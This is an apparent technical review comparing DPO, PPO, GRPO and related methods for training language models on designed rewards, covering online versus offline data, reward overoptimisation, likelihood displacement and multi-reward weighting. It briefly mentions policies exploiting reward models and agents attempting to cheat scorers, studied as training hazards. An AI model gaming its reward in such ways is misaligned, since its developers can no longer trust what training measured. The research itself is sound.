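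If PPO's advantage came from using a reward more fully, a better reward model should increase it. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. Choosing the best of 16 responses with the smaller model improved on the starting policy by 5.8 points, compared with 10.3 points for the larger one. With PPO training, the larger model raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that gain came from grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on more varied data did much better on RewardBench, a test of reward models, but PPO did slightly worse with it.

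The larger reward model helped more when the training prompts matched the test. With prompts from the grade-school mathematics training set, PPO raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. PPO could use these prompts without labelled responses. Online DPO could do the same, so this benefit comes from sampling new responses rather than from PPO's loss.

### The same loss on different responses

Later experiments kept the DPO loss and changed only the data. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated two summaries of each Reddit post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled the better one. One run trained on these pairs for five epochs, while the other generated and labelled new pairs in every round. Training on new pairs significantly improved win rate and reward. With fixed pairs, performance levelled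 off early and got worse after the first epoch.

Both runs had the same loss, the same scorer and the same initial responses, so the gap comes from refreshing the data. But the online run also received new judgments from a reward model almost five times the size of the policy. The policy may have learned things from those judgments that the first set of pairs didn't contain.

Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, removed this extra source of knowledge by training the reward model on the same human comparisons as offline DPO, starting from the same language model. Their theory predicts no gap in this setting. If the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same policy as DPO.

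*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a matching result for online training. Given the same comparisons and exact optimisation, online DPO and refitting a reward model produce the same policy in every round. Any gap between them must therefore come from different data, imperfect training, or models too limited to represent the reward or the best policy.

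Swamy and colleagues had Pythia models write 25 summaries of each post. They ranked the summaries with the reward model and used DPO to train on the best and worst. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
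| The same, for two epochs | 52.2% | Not tested |
| DPO on the starting model's own summaries | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs, then on the resulting model's own summaries | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The second and fourth rows used the same number of gradient steps, so extra training doesn't explain the lead of about six points. The lack of reward sizes in the data doesn't explain it either, because every run used only labels for which response won and which lost.

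Swamy and colleagues call the fourth row online, but the model generated all its summaries before DPO began, so it counts as offline under the definition that Lanchantin and colleagues use. Its lead must therefore come from something other than refreshing the data during training. The summaries came from the model being trained, whereas the human-labelled ones came from many different models. Each pair also matched the best of 25 summaries with the worst, which probably made the contrasts clearer than those in the human-labelled dataset.

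Another experiment supports the first explanation. When GPT-4o labelled pairs of the smaller model's own summaries, offline DPO reached 56.8%, and training on summaries labelled by the reward model reached 58.8%. When both methods used the model's own text, the lead shrank to two points. GPT-4o also judged the results, which may have favoured the model trained directly on its labels.

### When judging is easier than writing

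Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by noting that many tasks are easier to judge than to do. A short rule can check whether the figures in a summary match the report, while writing a good summary takes much more skill. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule from limited comparisons, and online training then searches for the policy that does best under that rule. Offline DPO has to find a good policy directly from the comparisons, and its search includes many policies that aren't the best under any simple rule.

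They prove that offline training would give the same result if it considered only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Nobody knows a practical way to impose this restriction other than training a reward model first.

As evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write, they varied the size of the reward model. One much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a larger one did no better. A larger policy did write better summaries. They then tried two tasks in which judging should be about as hard as writing:

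- For two-word summaries, a round of DPO on new samples raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- For a reward that counts words matching a hidden reference summary in order, new samples changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352. Another epoch on the old pairs reached 0.358.

Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of what the policy might write. In the other task, the reward model doesn't have access to the hidden reference, so its labels for new summaries are likely to be poor. If so, fresh responses wouldn't help, regardless of how hard judging is compared with writing.

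Swamy and colleagues also examine five rival explanations.

| Possible reason for the gap | Their evidence |
|---|---|
| New samples add information | The reward model knows only what was in the human pairs and the shared starting model |
| Offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference | The gap remains when both runs use the same regulariser |
| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the prompts raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger model |
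| Reward models make better use of varied data | With pairs from a single model, a round on new samples still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2% |
| Reward models generalise better to new text | Their experiments support this |

The reply about the regulariser is weak because the same formula can keep a policy near the reference on the responses in the dataset while failing to do so on the responses the policy generates, as the three-response example shows. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but deny that it explains all of it.

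They couldn't rule out that the reward model generalises better, which they attribute to judging being easier than writing. On held-out human comparisons, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model gave the recorded preference an average likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. They think the implicit reward does worse because it has to learn something as complicated as writing. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues counts against this, since the DPO model in it judged routes almost perfectly without ever producing a correct one.

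The information argument also depends on the reward being learned from the same human pairs. A program that checks the figures in a new summary adds information that no stored pair contained. For a team with a reward formula, this new information is therefore the simplest reason to expect fresh samples to help.

### Different losses on fresh responses

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most useful test, varying both the age of the responses and the loss in one setup. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, with responses scored by a program that checks answers, and separately on chat requests, with responses scored by a reward model. GRPO used the scores themselves, without dividing by the group's standard deviation, while DPO used only the pairs described in the first section.

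The table gives accuracy for MATH500 and judged results for the two chat benchmarks. The judge was GPT-4 for AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. The semi-online run refreshed the sampling model every ten updates.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
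| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh data mattered more than the choice of loss on MATH500, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Moving from offline to online DPO added 5, 30 and 12 points respectively, while moving from online DPO to GRPO changed the scores by −0.6, −7.9 and +3.9. The data didn't have to be completely fresh, since refreshing it every 100 updates gave 58.9 on MATH500.

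Lanchantin and colleagues describe online DPO and GRPO as performing comparably. This is accurate for mathematics, where the difference is smaller than the standard error. On chat the results differed, but each loss scored higher on one benchmark, so neither has a clear advantage.

The mathematics result provides little evidence about the effect of losing reward sizes, because the reward is either 0 or 1 and a pair of one correct and one wrong answer preserves the whole difference. DPO loses only the success rate, which GRPO uses to set the advantages. If one of eight attempts is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong attempt −1/8. If four are correct, the advantages are 1/2 and −1/2. DPO makes one pair in both cases. Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to this version of DPO.

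The chat result is more informative because the reward model gives graded scores and DPO uses only their order. Online DPO still did about as well as GRPO. This fits the earlier evidence that large differences between learned scores are often unreliable. It also shows that a pairwise loss isn't a serious disadvantage when the aim is only to raise a learned score and the responses are freshly sampled.

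The experiment doesn't show that DPO can follow a precisely designed reward. Each response received one score at the end, with no token or step rewards and no weighted sum of several goals. Even when Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics and chat together, each prompt had a single scorer. The chat reward model favoured long responses, so they chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted score but didn't add a length penalty to the reward. GRPO has no critic, so the experiment also doesn't test how PPO uses a dense reward.

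These results conflict with the failure of iterative DPO on code in 2024. A likely reason is that the pairs came from different sources. Lanchantin and colleagues took both answers from the model and skipped problems with no correct attempt, whereas Xu and colleagues filled in solutions from the dataset for such problems. The tasks, models and refresh frequency also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

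### The parts of each update

In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (December 2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues split each DPO and PPO update into a part that makes text more likely, a part that makes text less likely, and the weights that set how much each example counts. They trained Pythia 2.8B with offline DPO and with PPO. At intervals during training, they calculated whether each part would make the finished model's responses more likely.

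DPO's updates consistently moved towards the finished model's responses. At first the preferred responses drove this movement. From around step 3,500 the rejected responses also contributed, and after about step 5,500 the preferred responses worked against it. PPO's updates had a slightly negative effect, close to zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as exploration.

The weights relate most directly to reward sizes. In DPO, the top third of pairs by weight didn't consistently contribute more than the others, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the weights mainly prevent overfitting. In PPO, the weight is the absolute size of a token's advantage. The top third of tokens by weight had mostly negative advantages, while the middle third had mostly positive ones. Removing the top third lowered performance, and removing the middle third made training unstable.

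This suggests that PPO makes use of advantage sizes, but removing a third of the tokens also removes training data. Keeping every token and replacing its advantage with +1 or −1 would test the effect of size alone. The study also compares offline DPO with online PPO, so it has the same confound as the 2024 comparisons. DPO's steadier direction may reflect its fixed dataset. Running the same analysis on online DPO would help settle this.

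### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to apply the same shaped and unshaped reward to both PPO and DPO. The closest is *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026), which trains Qwen3.5-4B to interpret searches for games. It compares GRPO with GR-DPO, an offline method that also learns from reward comparisons within a group. The comparison uses two rewards, one that combines scores for several components of the task and one that is a single score for the search result.

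With the combined reward, GRPO showed signs of instability. Normalising each reward component before summing removed the instability, but the total reward was no better than GR-DPO's and the search rankings became substantially worse. With the single reward, GRPO reached a higher search score than GR-DPO, but the paper concludes that the choice between offline and on-policy training matters little in that case.

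This is a reason not to assume that online reinforcement learning always handles a complicated reward better. But the two rewards measure different things, so neither is a shaped version of the other, and the experiment did not use PPO or token-level shaping.

A better design would compare DPO and PPO with regression on reward gaps. Regression uses reward sizes and can run on stored or fresh responses, so it separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the fixed data. The table shows how three changes to the reward should affect the trained policy, with $w$ as the formatting bonus from the mathematics example. The second row assumes that the fault appears in new samples and that its penalty is large enough to reverse the preference in some pairs.

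| Change to the reward | Offline DPO | Offline regression | Online DPO | Online regression | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $w$ from 0.1 to 0.3 | No effect | Effect | No effect | Effect | Effect |
| Penalise a fault that no stored response contains | No effect | No effect | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| Give the same total reward earlier in the response | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Possibly faster learning |

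The first change isolates the effect of the loss, because DPO can't detect it even with fresh responses. The second isolates the effect of the data, because regression can't detect it in a stored file. These entries follow from the losses, so the experiment would mainly measure how large each effect is in a real model.

At $\beta = 0.2$, raising the bonus $w$ from 0.1 to 0.3 should multiply the odds of a well-formatted correct answer against a badly formatted correct one by $e^{0.2/0.2}$, or about 2.7, whatever the reference policy. Counting the two kinds of answer on new problems would show how close each method comes to this factor, which a general benchmark can't show.

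All five methods would need the same starting model, prompts, scoring program and number of scored responses, with several random seeds for each. The stored responses should come from the starting model. Otherwise the offline runs would also learn from a different source of text, and that difference seems to account for much of the lead in the Pythia experiments.

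## What this means for tasks that need a precise reward

A team with a carefully designed reward has to weigh how closely each method follows it against the extra compute that online training needs. A method that follows the reward closely also trains the model on any mistakes in the reward.

### What each method costs

PPO generates text throughout training and keeps three or four models in memory, while offline DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. Because the preference pairs and the reference policy never change, a trainer can calculate the reference log-probabilities once and then unload the reference policy.

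Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, measured the cost of online training for a research agent, a model that answers questions through many rounds of web search. They ran 50 steps of GRPO on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 64 GPUs. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, for a total of 1,100 to 1,600 GPU-hours, and the searches cost about $350. PPO would also have needed a critic. They estimate that the searches for training two other agents online cost over $2,900 for WebExplorer and over $4,300 for DeepDive.

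Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of their offline training at zero, but that leaves out data collection, which used live web tools. They kept 33,000 trajectories (complete records of an agent's steps), and a typical question in their dataset took 11.2 tool calls. If every call were a search at the price they assume, $1 per 1,000, those trajectories would have cost about $370, roughly as much as the GRPO run. Offline training still has an interaction cost, but only once, because every later run can reuse the data.

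PPO also takes more tuning, as the programming experiments by Xu and colleagues showed. DPO has fewer settings, but its results depend heavily on $\beta$ and on when training stops.

The work required by the two methods differs further when the team edits its reward. With PPO, the team changes the scoring function and reruns training, while with offline DPO it rescores the stored responses, relabels the pairs and retrains. If it saved the separate parts of each score, such as clarity and the number of false figures, rescoring is simple arithmetic. The team can then count the flipped labels to see whether retraining with hard labels is worthwhile.

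Comparing ten versions of a reward on stored responses takes little compute, but it can't show how a policy would exploit each version, because no policy is trained on them. Rerunning PPO does show this, but it takes a full training run for each version. Semi-online DPO falls between the two, both in compute and in how much exploitation it reveals.

### Errors in the reward

Suppose the program that checks financial summaries wrongly flags rounded figures, so that "about 3 million" counts as false when the report gives 3.04 million. Doubling the penalty for false figures under PPO also doubles the penalty for correct rounding. Hard labels carry this error only in pairs where it changes which summary wins. Bounding the reward would limit the damage under PPO, but it would also weaken the intended penalty for false figures.

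In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the first model's labels and optimised against the second, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of several responses. Optimising too far against the second model could lower the score from the first.

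DPO shows a similar pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once it is large enough, at seven values of $\beta$. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. When $\beta$ was low enough to allow a large move, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC.

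The win rates fitted a curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more than this particular formula.

Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate, so a team running DPO has to generate and judge responses from several checkpoints, which offsets some of the work that DPO saves. These results come from small models from 2024, but prolonged offline DPO also hurt performance in the 2025 experiments by Zhu and colleagues and in the 2026 comparison of fixed and refreshed pairs.

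### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO can also make the preferred response less likely. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's log-probability from −20 to −25 and the rejected response's from −20 to −40. If the policy started as the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, even though the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely. The loss doesn't control which other responses gain the lost probability. Guo and colleagues describe this as likelihood underdetermination.

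Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and trace it to preference pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. As a simplified example, suppose one direction in the network's internal representation measures how negative an answer is, and the output weights along it are −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". A DPO step that prefers "No" to "Never" moves the representation along this direction by an amount proportional to $1 - 2 = -1$. Multiplying by each weight gives logit changes proportional to +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The step raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

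This happened in real models even when they were trained on a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens whose probability rose most. In a more realistic test, DPO training intended to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

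To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal representations over the tokens of each response. If the sums are $H^+$ for the winner and $H^-$ for the loser, the score is

$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means a more similar pair. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

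Filtering may remove the comparisons that are most informative for a reward designer. Two summaries that differ in a single figure isolate the fault the designer cares about, but the model is also likely to represent them similarly. Training on reward gaps doesn't solve the problem either, since the analysis covers any loss that depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, including IPO and the regression loss in REBEL. Fresh sampling helps because, if bad responses gain probability, the policy starts to generate them and the scorer can then give them low scores.

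A fall in the probability of preferred responses isn't always a fault. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses dropped sharply on test data as well as in training, and describes this as potentially harmful to generalisation. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference policy has usually had supervised training on the preferred responses. The average implicit reward of those responses is then roughly $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, win rates improved at first while these probabilities fell, and declined only later. Whether the fall is harmful depends on which responses gain the lost probability, which a team can check by sampling from the trained model.

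### Long tasks with rare successes

An agent that works in a computer terminal for dozens of turns may fail every attempt at a hard task. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, GRPO then learns nothing from that task, because every attempt's reward equals the group average. With a success rate of $p$ and $G$ attempts per task, every attempt fails in $(1-p)^G$ of groups, which is 66% at $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$. Online DPO has the same problem because it can't form a pair from attempts with equal scores. PPO has a milder version of it, because a critic trained on almost constant returns produces advantages close to zero.

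In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) address this by rewarding progress. They built 1,170 training tasks backwards from known solutions. In one, the agent has to turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database. Because the correct result of every stage is known in advance, a program can grade the agent's files after each turn and give a progress score $\Phi$ between 0 and 1. A stage counts only as much as the weakest stage it depends on, so a correct sales total built on a wrong table earns nothing.

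At each turn, the agent receives the change in $\Phi$ multiplied by $\lambda = 0.25$. The untouched files have a score of 0, so over a whole attempt the reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{pass}] + \lambda\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where $s_T$ is the final state of the files. Potential-based shaping would set the last potential to zero to protect the best policy. Hu and colleagues deliberately don't, because the shaping rewards would then add up to zero for every attempt and all failures would tie again. Keeping the final term changes the objective. It ranks failures by how far they got, while any pass still scores 1.25 and any failure at most 0.25.

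The order of single attempts is therefore safe, but the order of policies isn't. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures end with an average progress of 0.9, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures average 0.1. Their expected rewards are about 0.33 and 0.27, so training favours the less successful policy. Hu and colleagues bound this risk. If the success rates are $p_1 < p_2$, the reward can prefer the first policy only when

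$$p_2 - p_1 < \frac{\lambda(1-p_1)}{1+\lambda} \le \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is at most 20 percentage points at $\lambda = 0.25$. A smaller $\lambda$ tightens the bound. They used 0.25 throughout without tuning it.

Qwen3.5-9B was trained on the same tasks with different rewards to isolate the effect of the reward. The training method was group-based, with no critic and no KL penalty. The table gives results on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

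| Reward | GPU-hours per step | Average score (0 to 1) | Tasks solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | | 0.25 | 1 |
| Pass or fail only | 16.7 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Pass or fail, plus the change in progress at each turn | 9.0 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Pass or fail, plus the level of progress at each turn | 9.7 | 0.29 | 1 |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. The trainer discards groups with equal rewards and samples replacements, so the pass-or-fail run needed almost twice as many GPU-hours per step. The evidence for a better final model is weaker, because the model solved only one more task and its average score was no higher than with the cruder progress reward in the last row.

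Training Qwen3.8-27B on the full set of tasks raised the number it solved within five attempts from 3 to 5. GPT-6 Astra also solved 5, but it solved 28% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 16% for the trained model. On 18 still longer tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, single-attempt success rose from 4% to 10%. These gains reflect both the new tasks and the new reward.

A program grades the files for the progress reward, so the model doesn't have to generate the extra continuations that made dense credit impractical in the mathematics experiments by Singh and colleagues. Building the tasks takes more work instead, because Hu and colleagues need a known answer for every stage of each task and require that 14 attempts to cheat the scorer all earn zero. Offline DPO could use the same scores to rank failed attempts that would otherwise tie, since hard labels can record that order, but Hu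 and colleagues didn't test this.

### Several rewards at once

Reinforcement learning can also lose detail in a reward. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can give different outcomes the same advantages. For example, with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. The table gives the advantage of the better response, and the other response gets the negative of that number.

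| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

With two responses, GRPO's advantages show only which response did better, just as a hard label does. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so winning on both rewards counts for more than winning on one. It then normalises again over the whole batch to keep the overall scale stable.

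Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs had the correct format.

Normalising rewards separately can distort an exact exchange rate that a team has set between them. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and formatting a weight of 0.1. If half the responses in a group of eight are correct and half are well formatted, GDPO counts correctness ten times as heavily, as intended. If only one is correct and half are still well formatted, the standard deviation for correctness is smaller and the ratio rises to about 15. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated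 Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises GRPO because adding raw rewards gives more influence to those that vary more. This is a fault when the scales are arbitrary, but it is how the formula should work when the team chose them.

Even a correctly specified weight may have little effect on the trained model. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a math competition benchmark, by at most 1.3 percentage points. One likely reason is that the length limit is much easier to meet than the correctness requirement. Once every response in a group meets the limit, the length reward adds nothing to their advantages, whatever its weight.

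Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3% (it was 85.6% before training). Lowering the weight of the conditional reward then steadily relaxed the length limit, as expected. The same change would also affect DPO, because at equal weights a short wrong answer would rank below a long correct one instead of tying with it.

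The condition also removes any distinction between wrong answers. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of that distinction by combining advantages instead of rewards. Suppose a token has an advantage of −0.3 for correctness, the main objective, and +0.8 for brevity. Adding them gives +0.5, so PPO would reinforce a token that makes the answer less correct. Their method shrinks the main advantage when the two conflict but never lets it change sign, which here leaves about −0.003. For PPO, they train a critic with one output for each reward and apply the rule at every token. They report the best results on the main objective across their tests. The rule suits a team that would never accept an error in exchange for brevity, but it would override a formula that allows such a trade.

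### When every attempt is expensive

Zhou and colleagues built their research agent, OffSeeker, entirely offline. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate successful trajectories collected with stronger models. The trained model then made several attempts at each task, and another language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. For DPO, they paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total.

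The table compares OffSeeker with agents trained online, on six benchmarks of web research and difficult questions.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B before DPO | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker 8B after DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer 8B, online training | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
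| WebSailor-v2 30B before online training | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | | |
| WebSailor-v2 30B after online training | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | | |

OffSeeker beat WebExplorer, an online agent of the same size, on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. It scored slightly higher than the 32-billion-parameter WebSailor on BrowseComp-ZH (26.6 against 25.5). Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strong research agent doesn't need online reinforcement learning, and their results support that at this size.

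DPO improved OffSeeker by 1.0 to 3.9 points, while online training improved WebSailor-v2 by 6.7 to 15.8, so the results don't show that online training adds little. The two agents also differ in size, data and starting ability, so the training methods don't account for all of the difference in gains. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO themselves mainly to measure its costs, and they don't include that run in their benchmark results.

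These benchmarks also do not test a precise reward. DPO used only the order of the evaluator's scores, and each benchmark measures whether the final answer is right. A team that wanted the agent to trade accuracy against the number of searches at a fixed rate could rescore the stored trajectories without running new searches. The team would then need soft labels or regression to teach the agent that rate, with pairs that differ in the number of searches.

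### Choosing a method

Many real tasks have more than one of the features below, and the recommendations can conflict. For example, a long agent task gains from online training, but expensive tools may limit how much of it is practical.

| Feature of the task | Method to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable graded reward | PPO or another online method that uses the scores; soft labels or regression if the responses are fixed | The losses show that hard labels omit reward sizes. In DocPO, which used GRPO, rank-based rewards scored more than two points below the alternatives. |
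| A score with an arbitrary scale | DPO with hard labels, or PPO with a bounded reward | Fu and colleagues found that large score leads predicted quality poorly. Online DPO roughly matched GRPO on chat in the tests by Lanchantin and colleagues. |
| Costly sampling | Offline DPO, with occasional new responses if the budget allows | Zhou and colleagues gained 1.0 to 3.9 points offline. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found refreshing every 100 updates as good as refreshing every update. |
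| Frequent reward changes | Soft labels or regression on stored, rescored responses for trials, then an online run with the chosen reward | This follows from the costs and the losses, without a direct experimental comparison. |
| A long horizon with few successes | Online training with an exact progress score | Hu and colleagues cut GPU-hours per step by 46%, but the 9B model solved only one more task. |
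| Several rewards with a clear priority | A secondary reward that counts only when the main goal is met | Liu and colleagues raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points this way with GDPO. The effect under DPO is untested. |
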